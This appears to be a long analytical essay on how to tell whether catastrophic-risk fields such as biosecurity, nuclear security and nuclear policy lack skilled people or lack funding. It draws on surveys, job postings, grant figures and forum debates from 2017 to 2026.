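Surveys in 2017 and 2018 made the need for staff look enormous. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (80,000 Hours, 2018) reports that the median leader would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Commenters pointed out that the same organisations were not hiring many people; 80,000 Hours estimated 30 to 50 hires over the previous year.

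The wording of the question explains part of the puzzle. The 2018 survey asked leaders how much money would make them indifferent to a typical recent hire "having to stop working for you or anyone" for three years. That measures the loss of someone the organisation has already found, tested and trained, which can be much larger than the value of another applicant. If finding and choosing a replacement takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000, an existing employee is worth $100,000 more than an equally good stranger. An organisation that can raise money easily will also name a high figure, because it has little use for another donation.

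80,000 Hours thought mistakes had probably pushed the answers up as well. Most leaders seem to have spent only a couple of minutes answering. They could easily picture losing a colleague, but not everything they might do with a million dollars or the management time they would get back. Leaders may also have made errors in the other direction, such as forgetting that a junior employee may become a manager and train others. 80,000 Hours concluded that leaders did value recent hires very highly, but that nobody should choose a career based on the exact amounts.

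In November 2018 it tried to correct the broader message with a list of nine misconceptions. It wrote that fields are rarely short of "talent" in general, and that people should name the missing skill. An organisation can be short of both money and people, or short of neither and held back by a lack of managers or a good plan. A shortage also doesn't make jobs easy to get. A typical hiring process accepts 1% to 10% of applicants, so even an employer that accepted three times the usual share would reject at least 70%. Some posts that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were already attracting so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell which were best.

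80,000 Hours kept its own definition, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically help it more by doing the job than by earning to give. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* objects that most people would take the term to mean that the organisation can't find staff. 80,000 Hours conceded that its definition works badly when the best candidates couldn't earn much elsewhere. For example, a brilliant historian with poor prospects in finance would help almost any think tank more as an employee than as a donor, however many other historians had applied.

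The correction came too late for many applicants. In early 2019 a pseudonymous German doctor published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which describes 20 applications that led to no offers. The doctor had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and employers paid for some of that time in only four cases. The doctor felt the movement was saying, "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you."

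Several of those applications were outside AI safety. The author spent 40 hours applying for an early-career biosecurity grant from Open Philanthropy and didn't get it. The Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research group, interviewed the author and then decided not to hire anybody. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, never replied. The author had approached both organisations speculatively, and neither had claimed to have a vacancy. One person's search is weak evidence about biosecurity in 2026, but it shows that someone with a medical degree and a strong record could fail to enter these fields while people described them as short of talent.

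*The career and the community* (March 2019) says the phrase "talent-constrained" misled recent graduates in particular, who had few skills from earlier jobs and became disillusioned when they couldn't find work. It warns that the proposed replacement, "skills-constrained", could mislead people in a similar way. That April, 80,000 Hours added a note to the 2015 article saying that the term had caused confusion and that the article might mislead anyone who read it without the later clarifications.

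An article published a month later gave the economist's definition and explained why employers could be short of senior people while turning away juniors. An experienced candidate may have to give up hundreds of thousands of dollars to join a non-profit, and is more likely to have children and a mortgage. A new graduate gives up much less and may care more about the status of the job. Low salaries therefore put off the people employers most want but hardly affect the number of junior applicants. Some leaders had argued that this didn't matter, because the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic. The author replied that willingness to accept low pay is a poor indicator of either altruism or ability. The author had no data on how far below the market these organisations paid, and proposed a survey to find out.

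By 2020 the discussion had shifted to what organisations need in order to use more people. According to a topic page on the EA Forum, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said in a November 2020 interview that the movement needed management to help train people, and that coordination might be the next limit. MATS now says something similar about mentors.

Applicants still make this complaint. Ball applied for about 25 jobs in the first part of 2025 and found that each had hundreds of applicants, and one had more than 1,200. She argued that many of these were ordinary communications or fundraising jobs that plenty of applicants could do well, so organisations should hire from existing lists of good candidates and stop implying that people were scarce. One person who replied estimated that more than 800 of the 1,200 applications were worthless. A member of staff at 80,000 Hours replied that five hiring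 rounds there had drawn between 91 and 137 applicants each.

The most useful reply cited a survey that asked leaders how much more valuable their first choice was than their second. The median answers were $50,000 for junior posts and $225,000 for senior ones. If those are right, a long search for the best candidate is worth the expense even when the runner-up is competent. Ball dismissed the survey because it had few respondents, who might all share the same assumptions. Another commenter calculated that the gap was about a third of the job's value, so the first choice working two-thirds of the time would be as good as the second choice working full-time. He doubted that this was typical, especially for junior jobs. He also doubted that employers could measure candidates so precisely, since a hiring process repeated with different test questions might well choose someone else.

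Ball's experience is good evidence of a surplus of applicants for general jobs, but it has little bearing on whether METR can find the researchers it wants. As the recruiter who supplied the re-advertising figures told her, employers can struggle to find people with a certain skill while people with that skill struggle to find work.

### Nuclear engineers

People add to the confusion when they quote general workforce figures as evidence about catastrophic risk. One of the most common is the 25% fall in American bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering between 2012 and 2022. It comes from the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey*, which asked 35 university programmes how many students had graduated. All 35 replied, and 31 gave degree figures, so the count is probably close to complete.

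The trend depends heavily on the starting year. ORISE's *Nuclear engineering degrees decrease to lowest level in more than a decade* (2024) gives 443 bachelor's degrees for 2010, 610 for 2012 and 454 for 2022, which is a large fall from 2012 but a small rise from 2010. ORISE's earlier *Nuclear engineering doctoral degrees spike to highest level in 52 years* (2019) gives 395 for 2009, which would make the rise 15%. Doctorates in 2022 reached their highest number since 1966. The 2022 figures are also four years old, and at least one department has grown since. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Undergraduate Student Enrollment* reports a record in autumn 2025, with 50 new nuclear engineering students.

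A fall in graduates creates a shortage only if employers want to hire more of them than there are. ORAU, the university consortium that runs ORISE, says enrolment isn't keeping up with predicted demand. Its prediction depends on how many reactors companies build. Allen's memo for the think tank Third Way, *Building the Nuclear Workforce* (2025), starts from executive orders that aim for 400 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2050, which would take many more workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects little new construction and almost no growth in nuclear engineering jobs, with 16,600 in both 2025 and 2035 (*Nuclear Engineers*, updated August 2026). It forecasts about 800 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation.

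Comparing 800 openings with 454 graduates would exaggerate the gap, because employers also hire people with master's degrees, doctorates and degrees in related subjects. Nuclear engineers earn a median of $133,970, compared with $108,620 for all engineers, but a high salary at one point in time doesn't show a shortage. Salaries that rose quickly while posts stayed open would be better evidence.

Some of the training problem is administrative. Congress set aside $100 million for nuclear safety training in the 2024 budget. Universities and companies applied for the first half of the money, but Allen reported in September 2025 that the government had neither decided on those applications nor invited any for the rest.

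Very little of this work concerns nuclear war. Allen is writing about people who would build, run and regulate reactors, and a reactor accident can be a disaster for a region without threatening a large share of humanity. The largest group of nuclear engineers, 21%, work in electricity generation. Another 17% work for the federal government, where some design naval propulsion systems and others regulate power plants. A few engineers help secure weapons material or verify arms-control agreements, and a warhead expert can be very valuable to a negotiating team. But the degree figures don't show how many graduates do such work or whether employers in those areas have vacancies.

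### Nuclear security staff

*Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026), a report for the Stimson Center in Washington, covers the "nuclear security workforce", which sounds much closer to the subject. Most of the jobs in that workforce involve protecting weapons, materials and power stations from theft or attack. McAllister also includes everyone in the laboratories and factories under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons. They number about 62,000, including researchers, production staff and administrators.

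McAllister reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 17 people and held an online discussion with 12 participants from industry, universities and the weapons complex. She also received information from the Air Force and Navy. These are sensible ways to learn why recruitment is difficult, but they can't measure how large a shortage is. The NNSA paid for the report and is one of the employers it describes.

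The clearest numerical gap is at the NNSA itself. In a 2020 study, the agency concluded that it would need 2,369 federal staff by 2026, but its budget request for that year was for 2,003, which is 366 people (15%) fewer. The request didn't include money for those 366 posts, so by the distinction above the gap is unfunded work, not evidence that the agency advertised the jobs and couldn't fill them.

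The military does not appear to have a great shortage of nuclear weapons guards. About 6,000 members of the Air Force's security forces and 1,000 of the Navy's masters-at-arms protect nuclear weapons. The Navy had filled 95% of its master-at-arms posts in January 2026, up from 92% a year earlier, and Air Force officials estimated a similar level for nuclear security. If 95% of the posts in both groups of nuclear guards are filled, about 370 are vacant in total.

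The Air Force reaches that level partly by filling nuclear posts first and leaving other security posts short-staffed. It also lacks mid-level officers with nuclear experience, because its promotion system rewards breadth and moves people to other jobs after they have trained. Much like the lack of research managers in AI safety, this is a shortage of a rare skill in a workforce that looks nearly full, and more recruits would not fix it quickly. The Air Force expects to need up to 1,000 more security posts as it modernises its weapons, so vacancies could grow.

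Evidence of a shortage at civilian power stations is mixed. Security workers had the highest turnover of any listed group in 2022, at 15.6%, and specialists who can defend industrial control systems are scarce and expensive. But participants in McAllister's discussion also complained that industry demand for security skills is weak. She cites a recruitment specialist who thinks that talent is plentiful and that delays and poor communication put candidates off.

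Some of this work reduces the risk of catastrophe. A stolen warhead could kill an enormous number of people, and an unexplained explosion might start a war. But guards don't decide how many weapons a country has, what it aims them at or when it would use them. The laboratories' main task is to maintain and modernise the arsenal, and people disagree about whether that makes nuclear war less likely. Both services accept guards with only a high-school diploma, so a rejected AI safety fellow is unlikely to be looking for most of these jobs. The vacancies also aren't evidence of hiring at think tanks or arms-control groups, whose hiring depends on separate and much smaller funding.

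### Public health staff

Claims about public health staffing cover an even wider range of work. The most widely quoted American estimate comes from the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, and the Public Health National Center for Innovations. In 2021 they calculated that state and local health departments needed about 80,000 more full-time staff, an increase of roughly 80%, to provide a basic set of services. They compared existing staff with the number those services would require and did not count advertised jobs that lacked applicants, which means much of the gap is again work that nobody has funded.

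Those services include tracking and controlling infectious disease, which would be essential in a severe pandemic, but also food inspection, maternal health and chronic illness prevention. A health department that hired ten more people might put only one or two on work that would help against an engineered pathogen, and would probably train even those for ordinary outbreaks.

The estimate is almost useless as a guide to biosecurity careers because the scales are so different. A gap of 80,000 is 500 times Bakerlee's count of people working full-time on existential risk from biology. Filling a tiny fraction of that gap would add more people than the field now has, but it might not produce anyone who could lead a project on his list.

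## What biosecurity organisations say they lack

Most people who say that biosecurity in the narrower sense is short of staff also fund or run recruitment for it. In early 2026, Abbey's *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* said that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team now thought biosecurity was probably neglected relative to AI safety at the margin. Pivotal argued that "the field lacks people" while inviting applications to its new biodefence fellowship. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, whose author helps launch mentored programmes, calls people the primary constraint. BlueDot Impact blamed slow progress partly on a lack of trained people, in an advert for someone to recruit and place them.

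All of them have reasons to talk up a shortage, though they also meet more candidates and projects than almost anyone else. A bigger difficulty is that their claims differ. Abbey compares the value of extra effort in two fields and doesn't mention vacancies. The post is a call for more talks, workshops and mentoring on biosecurity, because few programmes specialise in it and those that exist mostly cover its overlap with AI. Biosecurity could be neglected in this sense and still have more applicants than jobs.

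*AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a forum post about biological attacks planned with AI, reports that people at the forefront of the field say they have a clear plan and money, but not enough entrepreneurial people who could run a big project without supervision. Its author guesses that the next three to five such people who can't decide between the fields should choose biosecurity, partly because AI safety needs specialists, such as machine-learning researchers, more. That is very few people compared with the thousands who apply to AI safety programmes.

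### Which workers the four pillars need

The plan behind most of these appeals is called the four pillars. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, described it in August 2025 to Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The plan is based on the fact that pathogens can enter the body only through the lungs, the mouth or the skin. Defenders can therefore concentrate on those routes, even though somebody could design a huge variety of pathogens.

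Protective equipment mainly means elastomeric respirators, which are tight-fitting rubber masks with replaceable filters. They keep for 20 years in storage, and each filter lasts six months in use. Snyder-Beattie thinks mass production could cut the price to $5 to $10 per mask. At that price, 30 million masks for essential workers would cost $150 million to $300 million. The science is largely finished, so this pillar needs a chief executive and people who can run factories, warehouses and deliveries. ProEquip, a Coefficient Giving grantee, already works on an American stockpile, and Bakerlee wants somebody to do the same in other countries.

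Hardening buildings requires more experiments. The vapour of propylene glycol, the liquid in fog machines, kills airborne microbes, and American industry already makes enough for all industrial floor space and many homes. In an extreme case, families could use a leaf blower to push air through an improvised filter into a room, so that contaminated air can't leak in. Bakerlee's cleanroom project needs mechanical engineers and aerosol scientists, or a practical person who can get their advice, to test this in ordinary houses.

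Early detection depends on metagenomic sequencing, in which a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a wastewater sample or nasal swab instead of looking for known diseases. This requires laboratory scientists, but their work may not be the hardest part. SecureBio, a non-profit that runs such a network in the United States, wants to get usable results three days after taking a sample instead of fourteen. It expects most of the improvement to come from integration and operations work that needs logistics staff and software engineers, such as faster transport, automated sample preparation and better data processing.

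Medical countermeasures are the pillar that most obviously suits a biologist, but also the one these funders seem least eager to recruit for. Snyder-Beattie thinks vaccines and drugs would eventually end a pandemic but would come too late to be the first defence. Bakerlee calls them a secondary priority for now, partly because the pharmaceutical industry already spends so much on them. A newcomer with a biology degree may therefore have less of an advantage in biosecurity than one would expect from the field's name.

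Policy staff are useful for all four pillars, since governments buy stockpiles and regulate laboratories. One commenter told Abbey that strategy should be a fifth pillar. He pointed out that China, New Zealand, Australia, Taiwan and Singapore tried to keep Covid-19 out altogether, and that after adjustment for age they had fewer deaths than expected over the first two years. Islands can keep a virus out much more easily, so the comparison doesn't show how much the strategy achieved. But his proposal is reasonable, because officials have to choose a strategy before they can know how many masks they need.

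### Existing vacancies and projects without a leader

Bakerlee's ten projects mostly lack leaders, and he hoped to find at least one capable owner for each by the end of 2026. Taken literally, this is a shortage of about ten people, but each owner would then need to hire a team. For example, the philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio helped to start BioTrust, which checks who should get access to the riskier abilities of AI models, and BioTrust was soon looking for engineers and a credentialling lead.

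At a discussion in January, founders and chief executives in related businesses broadly agreed that protecting people from biological threats often depends less on new science than on ownership, incentives and deployment at scale (Hoover Institution, 2026).

*GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter on global catastrophic biological risks, lists 15 kinds of existing jobs, excluding a pool of contractors. Six have senior titles, including a chief operating officer, a science lead and a senior programme officer. Three are assistant or coordinator posts that someone early in their career might get. The 40% senior share is close to the 46% that AIS Hiring Snapshot found in AI safety, but the sample is small, organisations chose what to send to the newsletter, and one entry can cover several vacancies. *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (2026) has a similar mix, with planned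 openings for a policy lead and an AI evaluation lead, and a current opening for a senior manager of defence partnerships.

The July issue also names eight people who had just joined three of these organisations, all with titles such as associate director, chief of staff or senior programme associate. Biosecurity employers can evidently fill some senior posts. The newsletter doesn't report how long the searches took or how many suitable people applied.

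In a larger count, a member of staff at 80,000 Hours sorted the 287 biosecurity jobs that its board had posted in 2025 by the experience they required. Only 44 (15%) were open to entry-level candidates, and 40 (14%) required at least ten years' experience. Most of the rest asked for between one and nine years. Only about 160 people work full-time on the worst biological risks, so many of the employers offering these jobs must be outside that field.

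The count was a reply to an early-career applicant who had complained that biosecurity mostly selects experienced people. The applicant answered that many of the jobs marked as junior also require a master's degree or doctorate, or are open to senior candidates too. She thought somebody without a doctorate would be competitive for at most five to ten of the entry-level jobs then on the boards. Another commenter pointed out that employers may hire people with far more experience than they advertise for. The field is therefore probably less open to juniors than the tags suggest.

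It is hard to find out how long biosecurity posts stay open. Adverts often have a closing date but no opening date, and employers don't usually announce that a search failed. SecureBio stopped taking applications for its *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response* post in October 2025 and its *Metagenomics Scientist* post in February 2026, but those dates don't show whether SecureBio hired anyone. Biosecurity has no public evidence as good as Mendel's account of being the last candidate left for a grantmaking job in AI safety.

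SecureBio pays people to refer engineers, which suggests that advertising alone doesn't bring in enough good ones. Its *Bioinformatics Engineer* job carried a referral bonus of up to $4,500. The bonus is $5,000 for two software jobs that need no biology, with the first $150 due when SecureBio invites the candidate to a technical interview. The bioinformatics job also requires people to work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and comes without visa sponsorship, conditions that exclude many otherwise suitable people.

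Some willing people may also never find the work. A commenter under *If you’re agentic, work in biosecurity* complained that much of the field's knowledge is in private documents and chat groups, so newcomers can't tell what experts are thinking about. Secrecy is sometimes sensible, since a public list of weaknesses could help an attacker. But people who discussed *AIxBio looks pretty bad* agreed that worries about dangerous information had held back training and recruitment. Most of the four pillars are purely defensive, which is one reason Abbey feels able to encourage people to work on them openly.

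### The report of fifty applicants for each post

The strongest claim to the contrary is a rumour. Somebody hoping to do technical biosecurity asked on the EA Forum whether it was true that there were sometimes 50 or more qualified applicants for each role. They asked about entry-level and senior roles in laboratory and computational biology, explicitly excluding policy, and didn't say who had supplied the figure or which employers it described. Nobody seems to have answered, and biosecurity employers haven't published figures from their hiring rounds that could confirm or refute the claim.

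The ratio is believable for some jobs. Universities train many biologists, but only a few non-profits hire them to work on catastrophic risks. The early-career applicant described people moving from one short research post to the next because permanent jobs were so competitive.

Even if the ratio of 50 to one were accurate, there wouldn't be 50 people for every job, since people apply for several at once. If each applied for ten, there would be five people per job, which is still a surplus. The ratio also depends on who decides which applicants are qualified. Candidates may call themselves qualified if they meet the requirements in the advert, while an employer may use the word for people it would be happy to hire.

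SecureBio's bonuses suggest that the 50-to-one ratio doesn't hold for engineers. The leader of its detection project also told the early-career applicant that he would love more people to apply for the bioinformatics job, which he described as relatively junior, though it required at least two years' professional experience. The rumour and his account could both be right, because someone who can grow viruses in a laboratory usually can't build a system that processes billions of genetic sequences.

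The surplus also has little effect on Bakerlee's search. Fifty good candidates for a laboratory job might not include anyone who wants to start a mask company. Anyone who did start one would stop competing for the laboratory job and might create several others.

### The American government cuts

Government health agencies employ far more disease specialists than these non-profits do, and in the United States many of their jobs have disappeared. The Trump administration dismissed thousands of federal health workers over a single weekend in February 2025, according to ABC News' *Here's the Extent of the Fallout From Trump's HHS Purge* (2025). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut 30% of its workforce. In October 2026 its union said the agency was hiring more slowly than other health agencies, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE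 cuts* (2026).

The White House's pandemic preparedness office has shrunk even more, from 15 employees in 2024 to two now, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). Managers at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases told staff to remove references to biodefence and pandemic preparedness from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

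CIDRAP's *95% of CDC workers say Americans will die because of federal cuts* reports a survey in which 99% of CDC workers said that staff cuts and a lack of leadership had left the agency unprepared for a pandemic or another emergency. People who have just watched their colleagues lose their jobs are likely to say this, so their answers are better evidence of their mood than of how the agency would perform. Still, losing nearly a third of its staff has probably made the agency less prepared.

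Some posts are empty because a government has decided not to fill them, even though money and candidates are available. Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) describes programmes that Congress still funds but that have too few staff to function. The examples concern Alzheimer's disease, drowning and rape prevention rather than biosecurity, but they show that a government can create a staffing gap this way.

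The cuts should have put more experienced people on the job market while removing posts that newcomers might have filled. Nobody seems to have counted how many of those who left worked on severe pandemics, or where they went. Thousands of people were dismissed, and the non-profits could hire only a small fraction of them. If the group of 160 grew by half in a year, it would hire 80 people.

*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* lists government experience among the skills its author most wants, so these organisations should be very keen to hire some former officials. But Bakerlee says that public health has largely treated engineered threats as outside its scope or as a low priority. An epidemiologist who has spent fifteen years on influenza might need persuading that mirror bacteria deserve her attention, and she might prefer a job at a state health department to starting an organisation.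 The cuts therefore weaken the case that biosecurity lacks experienced specialists, but do little to supply founders.

### Money, and the two tests for a shortage

The American government spent roughly $24 billion on biosecurity in 2023, on a broad definition that includes defence spending. Philanthropists gave about $1 billion a year, according to a rough estimate from early 2024 that could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Most of the philanthropic money came from large health foundations such as Wellcome and Gates and went to disease surveillance, basic research and vaccines. Only about 4%, or $40 million, went to work on the worst biological catastrophes.

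That small share has since grown a lot. Coefficient Giving alone expected its biosecurity team to direct more than $100 million in grants in 2026. Divided among 160 people, that is $625,000 each, far more than a salary. In the same announcement, Coefficient Giving said that people with exciting proposals are often too slow to ask for money.

There are other new funders too. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising over $130 million in grants for resilience to AI. Biosecurity is one of four initial areas, but he doesn't give its share. The foundation plans to spend a combined $25 billion on AI resilience and medical research "in the years ahead". Intercept, a new $500 million fund, aims to end respiratory infections, and investors put $30 million into Valthos, which builds biodefence software. These sums cover much more than catastrophic risk,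 but some of the money will pay for the same air filters and detection systems.

Bakerlee's projects fairly clearly meet the funder's test for a shortage of people. His team has money and would presumably give up a good deal of it for a capable person to run the cleanroom project. The economist's test is harder to apply because most of these jobs have no advertised salary. But pay shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since ten project owners at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, about 3% of what the team expects to give away. If the team publicly offered that salary and attracted no one suitable, that would be much better evidence of a shortage than another appeal for people to come forward.

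For ordinary vacancies, the economist's test is less conclusive. SecureBio offered $130,000 to $170,000 for its head of biosecurity response, little more than the $130,000 to $150,000 for a metagenomics scientist, although it said it might make exceptions for outstanding candidates. Its senior cloud engineer can earn up to $220,000, less than half of METR's top salary. If SecureBio struggles to fill such jobs, higher pay might well help, and the shortage would be partly due to a lack of money.

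SecureBio's laboratory had that problem. It could process more than 80 samples a week but ran well below this level because sequencing supplies were so expensive, so another scientist would have achieved little there. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million to speed up and expand the system, which also creates more work for engineers. Hiring had depended on funding before. The detection project's leader once told keen software engineers that he wished he could hire them but that it depended on money and strategy. In another hiring round, the project, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, opened four posts after a grant from Open Philanthropy.

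Researchers in poorer countries may depend even more on funding. One commenter told Abbey that people there often have the interest and talent for biosecurity but few laboratories or surveillance projects where they can use them. He suggested cheap pilot projects, such as sampling the air in schools and clinics, which would train local researchers and help detect outbreaks.

Coefficient Giving could also spend its spare money quickly if Bakerlee finds the project owners he is looking for. The 30 million masks Snyder-Beattie has in mind would cost $150 million to $300 million, but his team expected to give away only $100 million in 2026. SecureBio says a detection system large enough to protect a whole country would cost significantly more than its new grant. A project leader who succeeds in either area would soon have to persuade a government to pay. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say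 they need a big funding bump* reports that American agencies are themselves asking for much more money to prepare for emergencies.

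## Hiring and money in nuclear policy and catastrophe resilience

Nuclear policy and resilience seem to lack money for jobs more than people to do them. A group of foundations that invited proposals for reducing nuclear danger in 2025 received nearly 500 applications and made 12 grants. ALLFED halved its team the same year for lack of money. There seems to be no public record of a think tank or resilience organisation that had money for a post and couldn't find anyone suitable. There is a stronger case for a future shortage of nuclear specialists, because older experts are close to retirement and there are fewer jobs in which younger ones could learn the same skills. This all applies to research, policy and advocacy, not to reactors or weapons plants, which recruit separately.

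### The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal

Private foundations pay for much of the nuclear policy work done outside government. Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, writes in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that people like him couldn't have made a career in the field without foundations. But foundations have been leaving the field for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, and only 25 did by 1994.

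The MacArthur Foundation, one of the two largest remaining funders, announced in July 2021 that it would leave the field too. It had wanted the world to stop producing weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate existing stocks by 2025, and its board no longer thought this realistic. According to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*, the foundation gave the field roughly $100 million between 2015 and 2020, then spent about $30 million on 52 final grants. It made the last of these in 2022, according to its *Nuclear Challenges* page.

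Estimates of the funding loss differ a lot. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private funding at about $47 million a year, including $15 million from MacArthur. She calculated an eventual gap of only $5 million because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, expected to start giving about $10 million a year. Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, describes a much larger fall, from $50 million to $30 million. Gross, in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, puts funding at $40 million to $50 million in 2026 and expects it to fall.

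The starting year explains some of the disagreement. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists annual totals and relies on the same database as Toma:

| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

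Todd's figures seem to reflect the fall in funding from 2019 to 2021, while Toma's $47 million is closer to a long-run average. Some of the swings may be artificial, because a foundation that awards a three-year grant may report all of it in the first year, and the latest totals may have been incomplete. But if the figures are roughly right, most of the fall came before MacArthur announced its exit, so MacArthur can't be the whole explanation.

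If a policy researcher costs $150,000 a year with overheads, filling Toma's $5 million gap would fund about 33 posts, and filling Todd's $20 million gap would fund about 133. The actual numbers would be lower, because grants also pay for travel and meetings. Even 33 posts would be a lot in a field where, by 80,000 Hours' count, three of the largest non-governmental organisations have about 70 staff between them.

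Toma had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". This is hard to reconcile with her own calculation that the field would lose about a tenth of its private funding. She also lists whether experts will move to other fields as an open question. Her better argument is that MacArthur supported several organisations with few other large funders. These organisations could lose most of their income even if the field's total funding hardly changed.

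The effects of MacArthur's exit are poorly documented. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy, for its 2024 article *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that nuclear security had the most acute problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving. MacArthur's own evaluation was more positive, finding that many of the field's core organisations had made progress in securing new funding. Neither source gives the number of jobs lost. Todd predicted that people with decades of experience would no longer be able to find work, but did not base this on a count.

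### The funders that came later

Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest private funder of nuclear work. In April 2025 it launched a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge (which helps entrepreneurs give money away), the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The consortium started with up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years, according to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025). If the consortium spends all of it in two years, it will give about a third as much per year as MacArthur did. Several of its members already funded nuclear work, so some of the money may replace grants they would have made anyway.

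The consortium's first round is the best evidence of how many people want to work on these problems and can't get paid for it. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) invited requests of $50,000 to $750,000. The 12 winners shared $5.44 million, an average of about $453,000 each, according to Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). About 2.4% of applicants won grants, a lower acceptance rate than MATS's. Even if every applicant had asked for the minimum, the requests would have totaled around $25 million, nearly five times what the consortium gave.

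These were applications for projects, though, so they don't show how many people were looking for work. One proposal can name a whole team, and many of those people will have had jobs already. The consortium spent just over half of its original pledge and opened a second round a few months later, so it may have been rationing a fixed sum. Some proposals were presumably weak, however, and it may have rejected most of them on their merits. Still, the situation is very different from Bakerlee's in biosecurity, where the funder has written the list of projects and can't find people to run them.

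In January 2026 Carnegie also announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations, which may include its share of the consortium's grants. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) lists an accelerator for new nuclear security professionals among the projects. Founders Pledge reports that contributions to its catastrophic-risk programme nearly quadrupled in 2025, to $10.8 million, but only some of this will reach nuclear policy. Its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) records $1.67 million in grants from the programme's main fund that year, spread over nuclear weapons, biosecurity, AI and other risks.

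### Whether nuclear policy has unfilled posts

Nuclear policy outside government is short of money by the funder's test. A think-tank director offered either another good applicant or a grant equal to the salary would probably take the grant, since good applicants seem easier to find. The Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that supports nuclear disarmament, surveyed 158 people in the field in December 2021, and two thirds named dwindling funding as the most critical challenge (*Evolving the Field*, 2022). Grantees have a reason to tell a funder this, but they could also have complained about recruitment, which isn't among the main challenges in the survey's summary.

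The economist's test is whether posts stay empty at competitive pay, and nuclear think tanks don't seem to publish anything like Mendel's account of hiring grantmakers. Some may well struggle to fill particular jobs. An organisation that wants a Chinese-speaking missile analyst with Pentagon contacts will have few candidates, however many graduates apply. But no public evidence shows that such vacancies are common.

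Government used to be the other main employer, and in the United States it has been cutting back too. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) describes layoffs at the Department of Energy, the loss of federal grants to outside researchers, and a plan to merge the State Department's two bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation. The association argues that outside organisations must now preserve the expertise. This is reasonable, though the association has an interest in saying so because it depends almost entirely on foundations and individual donors. In the short run, the cuts probably make it harder for newcomers to get think-tank jobs, because former officials will want them too.

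The best argument that the field lacks people is that it may need them later. Gross points out that many inspectors and negotiators learned their work by carrying out arms control treaties, and thinks that little else in peacetime could replace their skills. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. If the two governments negotiate another in ten years, they will need people who know how to count warheads on the other side's bases, and such people can't be trained in a few months at any salary. Nobody is advertising those jobs now. A funder who expected such a treaty might still want to pay people to keep learning, but would have to spend the money before it could relieve any shortage of talent.

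### Age, retirement and people who leave

Gross writes that these specialists are "aging out", and people often worry that nobody will replace them. The Ploughshares survey only partly supports that worry, because the field seems to have a middle generation. Nearly half of the respondents were millennials, who are now roughly 30 to 45, and 22% were 57 or older. However, the sample wasn't representative, and a third of it worked for grassroots or advocacy groups, which may be younger than the rest of the field.

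The 22% comes to about 35 people, the youngest of whom would now be about 62. How much their retirement matters depends on how many senior jobs they hold, which is unclear from the survey's summary. According to the summary, 42% of the older respondents were executives or senior leaders. That would be about 15 people, or a fifth of all the leaders in the sample, and would make older respondents slightly less likely than average to be leaders. But the wording suggests that 42% is surprisingly high, so the summary may mean that 42% of the leaders were 57 or older. In that case, nearly all the older respondents held senior jobs, and their retirement would open up two fifths of the senior jobs in the sample, if their employers could afford to replace them.

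There are no comparable figures for people who leave early. During the pandemic, Brosnan and Cater surveyed the nuclear policy community, partly to find out whether it was keeping its talent. The National Interest's *Tested by Crisis* quotes their conclusion that some students were "being pushed out of the field". The pandemic disrupted most careers, so this may not describe the field now. A former fellow wrote in Scoville Peace Fellowship's *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field* (2026) that many people who joined after the pandemic feel isolated. He calls this a serious human-resources problem because people with friends at work tend to stay longer. He may be right, but some people leave because their grants run out, and friendships at work wouldn't prevent that.

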